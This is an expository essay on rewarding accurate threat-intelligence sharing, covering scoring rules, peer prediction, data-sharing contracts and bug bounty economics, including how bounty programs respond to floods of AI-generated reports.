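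Jollès and colleagues' most direct evidence about the credits comes from users' 105 requests, 62 of which received at least one response. For one piece of malware, Formbook, contributors shared 80% of the domains while a request was open, and the request coincided with a peak in sharing. Offers of credits may have prompted people to look for the domains, but Jollès and colleagues point out that a wave of attacks could have both led users to request indicators and given contributors more of them to share. Many indicators also come from attacks that contributors happen to have seen, so rewards cannot produce them on demand.

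The study cannot separate these explanations because every contributor could earn credits from the beginning, so it has no period or group without credits for comparison. ThreatFox could test the credits by adding a bonus to randomly chosen requests and checking whether those received more responses. It would also have to check the quality of the responses, which the study did not measure.

ThreatFox has some protection against padding. abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that a person reviews submissions by default, and that contributors should not send fake indicators or any older than ten days. Contributors with a good record can become "trusted reporters", whose submissions skip the review. This saves the reviewers work, but a trusted reporter could pad a score more easily than a newcomer. The abuse.ch community page ranks people by their number of contributions in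 the past 30 days, so it rewards quantity. People gain little by cheating while credits buy nothing. If credits became valuable, people would have more reason both to contribute and to pad their scores.

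## Rewarding truthful reports

Any reward for volume, such as ThreatFox's credits, encourages contributors to pad their submissions. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe a mild case at the news site Slashdot, where users earned points for rating comments. Staff noticed that some users rated comments faster than anyone could have read them. Generative models now let contributors invent data in bulk, a problem that Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to solve in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*.

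Members may have reasons to report less than they know besides not wanting to help rivals. In one of the three models of data exchange in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), a member who understates how much it is willing to collect leads the others to collect more. It then collects more than it announced and benefits from their extra work too. In the other two models, understating drops the member below the others in the exchange, so it gets nothing from what they add.

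### When the truth comes out later

A community can reward accuracy instead of volume if somebody eventually finds out whether a report was right, for example by taking a suspicious file apart. Each member states a probability that the file is malicious, and the community later pays them using a scoring rule, a formula based on the stated probability and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other statement gives members a higher expected score than stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement gives them a lower one.

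The quadratic rule is strictly proper:

score = 1 − (x − r)²

Here r is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the file turns out to be malicious and 0 if it does not. A member who believes that a file is malicious with probability 0.7 and says so gets 0.91 if it is and 0.51 if it isn't, or 0.79 on average. Claiming to be certain brings 1 or 0, which averages 0.70. If p is the member's true belief, the expected score is

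1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The last term is the cost of misstating the belief, and it is zero only when r equals p.

Other scoring rules that look just as sensible can reward untruthful reports. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between x and r, the same member would expect 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1, so everyone would claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that converting a proper score into a percentage improvement over a baseline, as weather forecasters do, generally makes it improper. A community that ranks its members should therefore compare their raw scores on the same files.

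The community can also use the rule to pay for effort. Suppose half of the files that reach it are malicious. A member who does not look at a file can report a probability of 0.5 and expect a score of 0.75. If analysis would move the member's belief to 0.9 or 0.1, the expected score rises to 0.91. Honesty remains the best choice if the community multiplies all scores by the same positive number or subtracts a constant from them. If analysis costs 3, the community can therefore pay 18.75 × (score − 0.75). On average, this just covers the cost for members who analyze the file and pays nothing to members who report 0.5 without looking.

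Scoring rules work badly for files that are nearly always harmless. If only 1 in 100 is malicious, a member who always reports a probability of 0.01 already expects a score of 0.9901, and even perfect knowledge adds less than 0.01. The community would have to multiply the scores by more than 300 to pay for the same analysis. It does better using scoring rules on files that already look suspicious.

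### When nobody can check the answer

A community often never learns whether a report was true, or learns too late to influence anybody. What counts as true may also depend on the members' own reports. For example, if a community treats a file as malicious whenever most scanners flag it, vendors can make their answers count as correct by agreeing with one another.

Miller and colleagues proposed peer prediction, which pays each member by comparing their report with another member's. The simplest version, which pays a fixed amount for agreement, can discourage honest reports. Suppose 1 file in 100 is malicious, and each vendor's scanner independently flags 60% of malicious files and 1% of clean ones. Each scanner then flags 1.59% of all files, and only 38% of those are malicious, because clean files are so much more common. A second scanner flags just 23% of the files that the first one flagged.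 A vendor paid for agreement therefore does better by not reporting a flag, because silence matches the other vendor's answer 77% of the time.

Miller and colleagues instead treat each report as a prediction of the other one. A flag from one vendor implies a 23% probability that the second scanner will flag the file, compared with 1.2% if the vendor reports no flag. The organiser calculates these probabilities and scores them with a proper scoring rule when the second report arrives. Vendors need to report only what their scanner found.

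The organiser has to know how common malware is and how accurate the scanners are. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) requires only the frequency of each answer, estimated from past reports. It pays vendors for matching reports and divides the payment by the frequency of the matching answer. Two matching flags earn 1/0.0159, or about 63, and two matching reports of no flag earn about 1.02. The table shows a vendor's expected payment under each method if the other vendor is honest.

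| Scanner's result | Vendor reports | Plain agreement | Prediction, quadratic rule | Agreement divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 0.23 | 0.82 | 14.6 |
| Flag | No flag | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| No flag | No flag | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| No flag | Flag | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency works when seeing an answer raises its expected frequency by a larger factor than that of any other answer. When one scanner flags a file, the chance that the second scanner flags it rises from 1.6% to 23%, a factor of 14.6, and the chance that it doesn't falls.

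Vendors must send their reports before seeing the ones they will be scored against, or they could copy them. Holding back every report until all vendors have reported would delay warnings. Miller and colleagues avoid most of this delay by scoring each report against the next one to arrive, so the organiser can publish each report at once. The last few vendors have nobody after them, so the organiser keeps their reports sealed until all of them have reported.

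Under the frequency rule, a vendor that honestly reports every result earns an average of 1.22 points per file. A vendor that never looks at the files averages 1 point, whatever it reports. If analyzing a file costs 3 points, the community can cover that cost by subtracting 1 from each payment and multiplying the rest by 13.6. Most of the reward then comes from the 1 in 270 files that both scanners flag, where each vendor gets 843 points. On a typical file, a vendor gets 0.2 points.

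Such lumpy rewards are a problem if members care about anything other than their average reward. Suppose the community expels members whose total over the month's 100 files is below zero. An honest vendor avoids expulsion 51% of the time, while one that does no work and always reports no flag avoids it 53% of the time. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as every other strategy. They found that no existing mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible answers.

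### When members settle on an easy answer

Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium in all of these methods, but there are always others. For example, if everyone else reports no flag for every file, a vendor who reports a flag will never match anybody.

People find these equilibria quickly. For *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited over 3,000 people online to play a game about Halloween. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy from the same house, and a clown paid the players according to what they claimed to have received. One peer-prediction rule pays each player $0.91 on average if everyone is honest, but $1.20 or $1.50 if all make the same claim regardless of their candy. When uninformative claims paid better than honest ones, most players in groups of three or four that played repeatedly coordinated on them. Rules that made identical claims unattractive stopped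 players from making those claims but did not make the players honest. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

The players could see their candy without effort, so the experiment does not show whether peer prediction would get people to do hard work. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable. But members of a security community also deal with each other repeatedly in small groups, so they too could learn to coordinate. A survey that the researchers cite is more encouraging, because psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related method rewarded honesty.

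One solution is to reward members only for agreeing more often than they would by chance. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a version that pays two members when their reports on the same item match and charges them when their reports on different items match. Members who always give the same answer match on everything, so their rewards and charges cancel out. The table shows the average payment per file when all vendors follow the same strategy. In the last row, they ignore their scanners and flag the 10% of files that have no digital signature.

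| What all vendors do | Plain agreement | Divided by frequency of current reports | Same file minus different files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.976 | 1.22 | 0.007 |
| Never flag | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag unsigned files | 1 | 2 | 0.18 |

Both repairs reward honesty more than universal silence. Neither helps if the vendors can coordinate on something easy to see, such as a missing signature, because they then agree perfectly without doing any analysis. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that any mechanism has this problem if it relies only on members' reports and is designed without advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. For each such mechanism, there are situations in which every member prefers an equilibrium based on an easily observed signal to the honest one.

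An organiser who knows members' shared expectations can use the scoring rule in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), which makes honesty pay more than any other equilibrium for yes/no answers. Without that knowledge, this is not always possible. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves for a large class of mechanisms that honesty can never pay strictly more than an agreement to swap the labels, with everyone calling malicious files clean and clean files malicious. Vendors are unlikely to swap labels by accident, so in practice the signals that take little effort to obtain are the greater danger.

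A minority can also profit by colluding. Suppose 20% of vendors flag unsigned files, the rest are honest, and a missing signature is unrelated to whether a file is malicious. Under the frequency rule, the colluding vendors earn 1.57 per file and the honest vendors 1.09. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) tested several mechanisms with 80% of members honest and the rest following a common alternative strategy. Two mechanisms that scale the reward for agreement paid more for some dishonest strategy, such as answering at random, than for honesty, while the paper's own mechanisms still favoured honesty. The tested strategies ignored the items, so they did not include coordination on a signal that is easy to check.

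Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until the reports are in to choose at random whom to compare each member with, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. They also show how a group of at least three can balance its budget by charging each member for another member's payment. The payments then add up to zero, so the group cannot collect more by colluding. But if all the members stop looking at files, they still save themselves the work of analyzing them.

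### Checking a few reports

A community that can establish the truth for some files may not need peer prediction at all. It can check a random selection of reports, pay for accuracy on those, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. If it checks each report with probability c, members do the work when

c × (extra reward for analysis if checked) ≥ cost of analysis

In the earlier example where half the files are malicious, analysis raises a member's quadratic score from 0.75 to 0.91. If the community pays 100 times the score on the reports it checks, the extra reward is 16. Analysis costs 3, so the community has to check at least 19% of reports to make it worthwhile. Honesty is then each member's best choice whatever the others do, so there is no bad equilibrium.

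Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for every mechanism of this kind they knew of, combining the checks with peer prediction requires more checks than using random checks alone. Random checks alone only have to give each member, individually, a reason to report truthfully. Peer prediction also rewards members for matching one another's low-effort reports, so the checks have to be frequent enough to outweigh that reward. The proof considers only the amount of checking, not the size of the rewards, so it suits communities that reward members with points but not necessarily those that pay them money.

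A community can do fewer checks if it concentrates them on members who claim to be highly competent. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a mechanism in which members report how competent they are, and above a certain level, those who claim more are audited more often. Checks on threat reports should include recent files, because attackers can pass tests based on known malware.

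### Members who profit from a lie

The calculations so far assume that members care only about their rewards and their effort. But an attacker who runs one of the scanners also wants its malware to go unnoticed. The attacker knows the file is malicious, so it expects the second scanner to flag it 60% of the time. Under the frequency rule, reporting the flag would earn 37.7 points on average, and hiding it would earn 0.4. If each point is worth $13.60, enough to cover $3 of analysis, the attacker gives up about $510 by hiding the malware.

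A vendor that falsely flags a rival's program to make customers distrust it loses even less. It knows that the program is clean, so it expects 0.63 points from a false flag and 1.01 from an honest report, a difference of about $5. The penalty for hiding malware is thus about 100 times the penalty for flagging a clean program. A false flag earns little because two scanners rarely flag the same clean file, but an honest report of no flag also earns little, so the difference is small.

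Miller and colleagues point out that an organiser can scale up rewards to outweigh any outside gain up to a chosen size. This soon becomes impractical. To deter an attacker who would make $100,000 from undetected malware, each point would have to be worth about $2,700. Honest vendors would get an average of $590 for every file they scanned, and might spend far more on analysis than the analysis was worth. Scaling can offset small conflicts of interest, but a community has to limit the weight of any one member's report to keep serious attackers from distorting its decisions.

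### Judging a whole collection of data

Members may share thousands of samples at once, and a dishonest one can mix invented samples with real ones. A mechanism has to reward honest reports more than dishonest ones while still rewarding members for sending more genuine data. Clinton and colleagues based theirs on the Cramér-von Mises test, a statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same source. Their mechanism scores each member in four steps.

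1. Pick one item at random from the other members' data and set aside some of their remaining items for comparison.
2. Find the share of the comparison items that are no larger than the chosen item on some numerical feature, such as file size.
3. Predict that share from the data the member submitted.
4. Square the error. The average over many features is the member's loss, and a lower loss earns a higher reward.

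If 46% of the comparison files are no larger than the chosen one and the member's data led to a prediction of 40%, the loss on that feature is 0.0036.

In the exact version, the organiser starts with known probabilities for what the data might look like and uses the member's submission to make the best possible prediction. Altering the data can only make this prediction worse on average, so honesty is an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues' method, where the organiser does the calculation on the member's behalf, uses the same idea. More genuine data also lowers the expected loss if each new item is informative.

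Nobody can easily write down such probabilities for text or images. A simpler version uses the share found in the member's own data, combined with some items from the others, as the prediction. Honesty is then only approximately an equilibrium, because a lie might lower a member's expected loss by up to

¼ · (1/a + 1/b)

where a is the number of items behind the prediction and b the number of comparison items. With 1,000 of each, the limit is 0.0005. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An honest member's expected loss is never above the same limit, and no loss can be below zero, so the guarantee does not rule out a lie that removes almost the entire loss.

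The evidence that the simpler version works in practice therefore comes mainly from experiments. Clinton and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated members 500 genuine questions about articles, and had one member double its collection by adding sentences generated by a small language model. The mechanism used 768 features that another language model computed from each sentence. The cheating member's average loss was 0.0011, compared with 0.0003 when it was honest. With 2,500 questions each, the losses were 0.0005 and 0.00003. Submitting invented pictures of flowers also raised the loss.

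Three standard statistical measures also passed these tests. In a simulation with yes/no data, the researchers tried two ways of inventing data. Each standard measure rewarded at least one of them, but the exact version rewarded neither. The researchers did not test fakes that members designed to fool the mechanism, or fakes from stronger models.

A community can use this method without money by giving members with lower losses more of the others' data. But it assumes that all members' genuine data come from the same source. Hospitals and power companies face different attacks, so an honest power company in a community of hospitals would appear to be cheating. The method could also penalise the first member to see a new kind of attack, although that member's reports are the most useful. It works better for routine data that everyone sees, such as samples of common spam, than for warnings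 about something new.

### Making it costly to hide data

Checks for invented data do not stop members from holding back real data. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that train predictive models on their data and compete on the models' quality. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a customer who visits accepts its offer. More data always improves a firm's precision, but sharing its data helps its rivals take its customers.

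Their contract raises every firm's precision by the same factor, which leaves the firms' relative market shares unchanged. The firms send their data to a trusted pool, and each gets back enough to satisfy

P(N) = P(n) · P(total) / P(largest)

Here n is the amount a firm declared, N is the amount it ends up with, and P gives the precision a firm can reach with a given amount of data. The total is everything in the pool, and the largest is the amount from the firm that declared the most. That firm receives the whole pool.

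For example, let P(n) be n/(n + 1,000), and suppose firm A has 3,000 samples and firm B has 1,000. A's precision rises from 0.75 to 0.80 when it gets all of B's data. B's precision has to rise by the same factor, from 0.50 to 0.533, which takes 143 of A's samples. If the two firms make up the whole market, A keeps 60% of it and both profits rise by 6.7%.

If B declares only 500 samples, it gets 28 from A instead of 143. A also improves less, but B's profit is still about 6% lower than if it had declared everything. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that firms cannot gain by declaring less than they have, and that the contract is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other division of the data would make one firm better off without making another worse off. In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, firms gained most when prediction was difficult or they started with similar amounts of data.

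This protects only against understating. If B padded its 1,000 samples with 2,000 fakes, it would appear to have as much as A and receive all of A's data, so the pool would also need a way to detect fake samples.

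## Bounties and the flood of cheap reports

A software maker can often check a reported flaw by trying to reproduce it, so these reports are easier to reward than most. In a bug bounty program, the maker publishes a price list, outside researchers report flaws privately, and the first valid report of each flaw earns the reward. Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

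A software maker that receives 100 reports covering 15 real flaws pays only 15 rewards, one per flaw, but someone has to check all 100 reports. Writing a plausible report used to take skill and time, which limited how many came in. AI tools have removed most of that effort.

### A race against attackers

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a bounty as a race between expert researchers and attackers. A software maker first chooses a release date and a bounty for each type of flaw, severe or minor. Researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search. The software may still contain a severe flaw, which expert researchers look for to earn the bounty and attackers look for to exploit. If an attacker finds it first, the maker learns of the flaw from the attack and fixes it, so the experts have nothing left to report. Less skilled researchers look only for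 minor flaws, which attackers ignore.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, use a version of the model in which each side responds to the other's effort. Suppose n experts each search with effort a, and m attackers each search with effort b. The chance that a particular expert finds the flaw first is

((s − 1)/s) · a / ((n − 1)a + mb), where s = n + m

The attacker's formula mirrors the expert's. An expert who wins gets the bounty plus a gain in reputation, and an attacker who wins gets the proceeds of the attack. The model subtracts the square of each searcher's effort from their gain, so doubling the effort quadruples the amount subtracted.

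For example, suppose there are ten experts and ten attackers, the reputation gain is 10, and an attack brings in 96. The table shows the equilibrium for a flaw present at release.

| Bounty | Attackers find it first | Researchers find it first | Maker's expected cost if an attack costs it 30 | Maker's expected cost if an attack costs it 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 8% | 28.6 | 95.4 |
| 10 | 87% | 16% | 27.6 | 88.4 |
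| 20 | 79% | 22% | 28.3 | 83.9 |
| 40 | 68% | 33% | 33.5 | 80.9 |
| 60 | 59% | 41% | 42.5 | 83.6 |

The two chances add up to slightly more than 100%, a known quirk of the formula. A higher bounty makes researchers search harder, which leads attackers to search less because they win less often. But the maker also pays more for each flaw researchers find, so beyond some point a higher bounty costs more than it saves. Of the bounties in the table, 10 is best if an attack costs the maker 30, and 40 is best if it costs 100.

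Gal-Or and colleagues also studied private programs, which admit only invited researchers, and found that a maker should invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects. In their model a bounty makes an earlier release worthwhile, but they caution that in practice this holds only if the maker can check reports and ship fixes quickly. A bounty also keeps flaws secret, since researchers must report privately to get paid. This gives the maker time to write a fix, but users meanwhile don't know they are at risk.

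### What happened when Google tripled its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards had barely changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the flaws researchers reported from January 2023 until the increase with those reported in the following six months. For comparison, they used two other Google programs whose reward tables did not change. The table gives monthly averages for the program that raised its rewards. Elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of flaws divided by the percentage rise in the average reward.

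| Type of flaw | Flaws a month, before | Flaws a month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The rate at which researchers found flaws responded most in Google's most sensitive services, rising from roughly one every three months to more than three a month, an elasticity of about 7. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on few flaws, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 32.

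The evidence that the money caused the increase is stronger for these valuable flaws than for the total. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found one for the most sensitive services but not in the total. When Wang and colleagues left out Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty program that October, the rise in the total disappeared but the rise in valuable flaws remained. The comparison programs showed no significant change in any type.

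After the increase, about as many people as before sent their first report each month, but a few of them were unusually productive. Established researchers shifted towards the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find flaws incidentally and care little about the size of the bounty, while a professional minority seeks the highest bounties.

Google's average monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw reported if the higher rewards caused all the additional reports. That is almost three times the new average reward, because Google also paid more for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. A software maker therefore does better to raise rewards only for the flaws it most wants reported.

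Oyama and colleagues cite an older study with a similar result. Across more than 3,800 program-months on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, the typical program got few additional reports by paying more. All these data predate the spread of AI tools for finding flaws.

### A minute to write, hours to check

Turso, a database company, paid $1,000 for each confirmed flaw that corrupted data. It ended the program because a submitter needed perhaps a minute to generate a report that took its staff hours to read and answer, according to *AI Spam Submissions Killed Turso's $1,000 Bug Bounty Program*. Someone who values their time at $30 an hour spends 50 cents' worth of it on each report, so submitting them is profitable if more than one in 2,000 wins the bounty. If each report takes two hours to check, 2,000 reports take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's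 full-time work.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. During 2025 the project received a growing number of AI-generated reports about flaws that did not exist. LWN, a Linux news site, describes his attempts to stop them. A form asked submitters whether they had used AI, and three or four said yes before people stopped admitting it. Submitters he banned could return the next day with a new account, a form of whitewashing that is always possible when identities are free. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended its bounty in January 2026.

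Other programs kept paying but made reporting harder. Oyama and colleagues list the rules that bounty platforms and some makers introduced. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward. Code4rena sets each researcher's limit by their record of valid reports, and the Node.js project blocks newcomers without a record. In *raising the bar*, GitHub tells researchers to build a working demonstration of a flaw before they report it. Researchers on Cantina put down a deposit.

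*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reported in March that Google's bounty for its open-source software would require stronger evidence for some reports, such as a reproduction of the flaw in Google's automated testing service. That was evidently not enough, and on 1 October the program stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027.

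### Real flaws in large numbers

At curl, meanwhile, the reports had improved. The project resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March 2026, and a month later Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the flood. Developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

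By autumn, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from those weeks, Stenberg described hundreds of recent reports, all written with some help from AI. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, although in April he had expected about 50 for the whole year.

Better AI tools explain part of the improvement in curl's reports, since other projects saw it too. Rewards may explain why Google's reports did not improve as well. curl had stopped paying for reports, so people who sent junk in the hope of a reward had no reason to continue, whereas Google was still offering rewards. The comparison is loose, because Google's program covers many projects and the company published no figures.

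Valid reports still take time to process. In November Anthropic, which scans open-source projects for free, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. curl's developers checked them and judged five to be real vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Many reports included a proposed fix, but people usually had to write the final one, and eleven of the problems were still open when Stenberg described the episode.

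According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), reviewers once had to spot obviously bad reports and now have to decide whether a well-written one describes a real flaw. Good writing is no longer a sign of careful analysis. An AI tool can also report a flaw as new when developers have already fixed it quietly, and there may be no public record of the fix. At curl, by contrast, most reports point to something real, and the work is deciding how serious it is, fixing it and releasing the fix. Users then have to install the new version.

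HackerOne runs the Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund. The program has paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 to make open-source software more secure. About 80% of the money went to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) reported that the program had stopped taking submissions while HackerOne considered how to change this split.

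curl's developers took all of July 2026 off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and other posts from that period, reported that nothing urgent came up and that the team felt relieved, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. The project had promised to keep helping customers who paid for support, and he had thought that this might bring in new ones. None signed up. He took this to mean that companies using curl were not worried, but it is also what one would expect if each company hoped that others would pay.

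Since 26 October the project has asked researchers to report minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions fall into this group. Public reporting gives up the secrecy that a bounty usually buys. Stenberg accepts that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws, and says the project sees no way to avoid it.

The race model helps explain why easier searching has made matters worse for makers without clearly helping attackers. Suppose AI tools cut the cost of effort to a quarter for both sides. In equilibrium everyone searches twice as hard, both sides win as often as before, and the same number of researchers take part. But the maker has to check the reports from twice as much searching. The model assumes that both sides get equally good tools and that somebody eventually finds every flaw, so it leaves out the benefit of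 removing flaws that nobody would otherwise have found.

### Barriers that attackers never meet

Rules against junk reports make it harder for researchers to take part in a bounty but don't affect attackers, who don't take part. Oyama and colleagues added this to the race model. Each researcher faces a participation cost, which may be money, time or loss of privacy, and joins only if the expected gain covers it. The maker also pays to check reports, and they assume this expense equals β times the researchers' total search effort.

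In the main example, there are ten attackers, the chance that the software contains a severe flaw is one half, and an attack costs the maker 30. The bounty stays at 20.46 while the participation cost rises by 36%, an increase chosen to produce a large fall in the number of researchers. Solving the equations gives the following results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who take part | 25.8 | 8.8 |
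| Effort of each researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort of researchers | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Chance that attackers find an existing flaw first | 58% | 81% |
| Maker's expected damage | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Maker's expected bounty payments | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| Maker's checking bill | 9.25β | 3.68β |

With the barrier, the maker loses 3.56 through additional damage and saves 2.38 in bounties, a net loss of 1.18 before counting the savings on checking. Researchers put in less effort, which saves the maker 5.57β in checking. The barrier therefore leaves the maker better off only if β is above 1.18/5.57, or about 0.21.

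A platform might not notice the harm, because figures such as the average reward per researcher improve even as attackers win more races. Each remaining researcher has fewer rivals, so their chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The threshold rises with the damage an attack would do, from 0.12 when the damage is 10 to 0.85 when it is 100. Barriers are therefore most likely to hurt the makers that an attack would damage most. The 0.85 figure needs care because, at that level of damage, the barrier drives out every researcher. The barrier then benefits the maker only in the sense that the maker would do better without a program.

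Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured β for a real program. If attackers gain less from an attack than the example assumes, the threshold can fall as low as 0.03. The model also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. Some evidence suggests that they often look for different ones, in which case losing researchers helps attackers less.

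In the main example, a maker that resets its bounty after the rules change never gains from the barrier, because it could already have reduced the number of researchers by paying less. If β is 0.20, it raises its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7 but keeps only 42% of its researchers, and its total cost rises from 14.6 to 15.0. Some makers do adjust their bounties. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reported that Google had raised its rewards for Android and cut those for Chrome, partly because AI had made it easier to explain a flaw and propose a fix.

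The model's most important omission is junk reports, which the rules exist to stop. Adding them to the model is simple. In the main example, even if checking genuine researchers' reports cost nothing, the barrier would lower the maker's total cost if it saved more than 1.18 in checking junk, about 9% of the original cost of 13.1. That is not a large saving for a program where most submissions are invalid, as at Google.

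A maker can also run a cautious test on its own records. Oyama and colleagues show that a barrier has certainly helped if the savings on bounties and checking exceed the cost of one attack multiplied by the number of valid severe reports lost. If a maker receives 15 such reports a year instead of 20 and an attack would cost it $200,000, the barrier must have saved it more than $1 million to pass. A barrier that fails this test may still have helped, since attackers will not find every flaw that researchers miss.

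### Whom each rule keeps out

How much a rule costs in lost researchers depends on whom it stops.

| Rule | People who send reports in bulk | Skilled newcomers | Established researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Stops those whose reports rarely win | Stops those without spare money | Little effect |
| Cap on new accounts | Slows each account, but they can open more | Delays them | No effect |
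| Minimum track record | Stops most of them | Stops them too | No effect |
| Working proof | Stops those without good AI tools | Some extra work | Stops some valid reports |
| Filter | Removes some of their reports | Wrongly rejects a few | Wrongly rejects a few |

Deposits come closest to charging only the people who send junk reports. According to Cantina's *deposits for bounty submissions*, researchers get their money back for valid reports and honest mistakes, but lose it for spam, low-effort or AI submissions, and exaggerated claims of severity. Suppose the deposit is $100, as in the platform's example, and the bounty is $1,000. If a sender loses the deposit on every failed report, bulk submission pays only when more than one report in eleven earns the bounty, compared with one in 2,000 without a deposit. Someone still has to check each report and decide whether a failure was an honest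 mistake.

That decision is getting harder. Every report to curl now involves AI, so a platform that kept the deposit for any use of AI would penalize every reporter. According to Stenberg, both people and AI tools are bad at judging severity, so an honest researcher could easily lose a deposit by overrating a real flaw.

Caps and track-record requirements apply to accounts, so they work only as well as the platform can stop people from opening new ones. Requiring a track record is the stronger barrier because people have to find real flaws to build one, but it also excludes people with no history. Some of the newcomers who joined Google's program after the 2024 increase were among its most productive researchers, and a rule like Node.js's would have excluded any who had no record on the platform.

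Proof used to be the most laborious part of a report, but according to Stenberg it now takes "just a prompt or two". Requiring it therefore deters fewer people than before, but still saves checking time because a reviewer can run the demonstration. The requirement can also block valid reports. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because GitGuardian had not proved that the keys worked, which would have required carrying out an attack.

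Filters judge the report itself and burden genuine researchers only when they reject a valid report. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested AI models on 9,942 published HackerOne reports, 1,400 of them invalid. GPT-5 classified 82% of the test reports correctly, but accepting every report would have scored 86%. It caught only 28% of the invalid reports and rejected 9% of the valid ones. A smaller model that the researchers trained on past decisions caught 43% of the invalid reports and rejected 4% of the valid ones.

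If 15 of every 100 reports are valid, as at curl, the smaller model would remove about 36 of the 85 invalid ones and wrongly remove a valid one less than once per 100 submissions. That would be a useful saving, but a maker would still have to check the other 63 or so. Newer models may do better, but published reports from past years are also easier to judge than reports polished with the same kind of model.

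Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports that had received different decisions and found that reviewers tended to favour the researcher with the higher reputation. A filter trained on those decisions could learn the same preference, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

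## Reporting duties and legal protection

A company that has suffered a breach knows how the attackers got in and what they took, and no outside researcher can supply that information for a bounty. Governments can make sharing it safer by protecting companies from lawsuits and publicity, or they can require companies to report it and punish those that don't.

### Making sharing safer

The Justice Department tried to ease American companies' fear of antitrust suits by assuring them that it would not treat ordinary sharing of security information as anticompetitive. But the Congressional Research Service reported in 2015 that some people still saw unresolved legal questions. The department's guidance does not prevent a customer or a rival from suing. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which put the protection into law.

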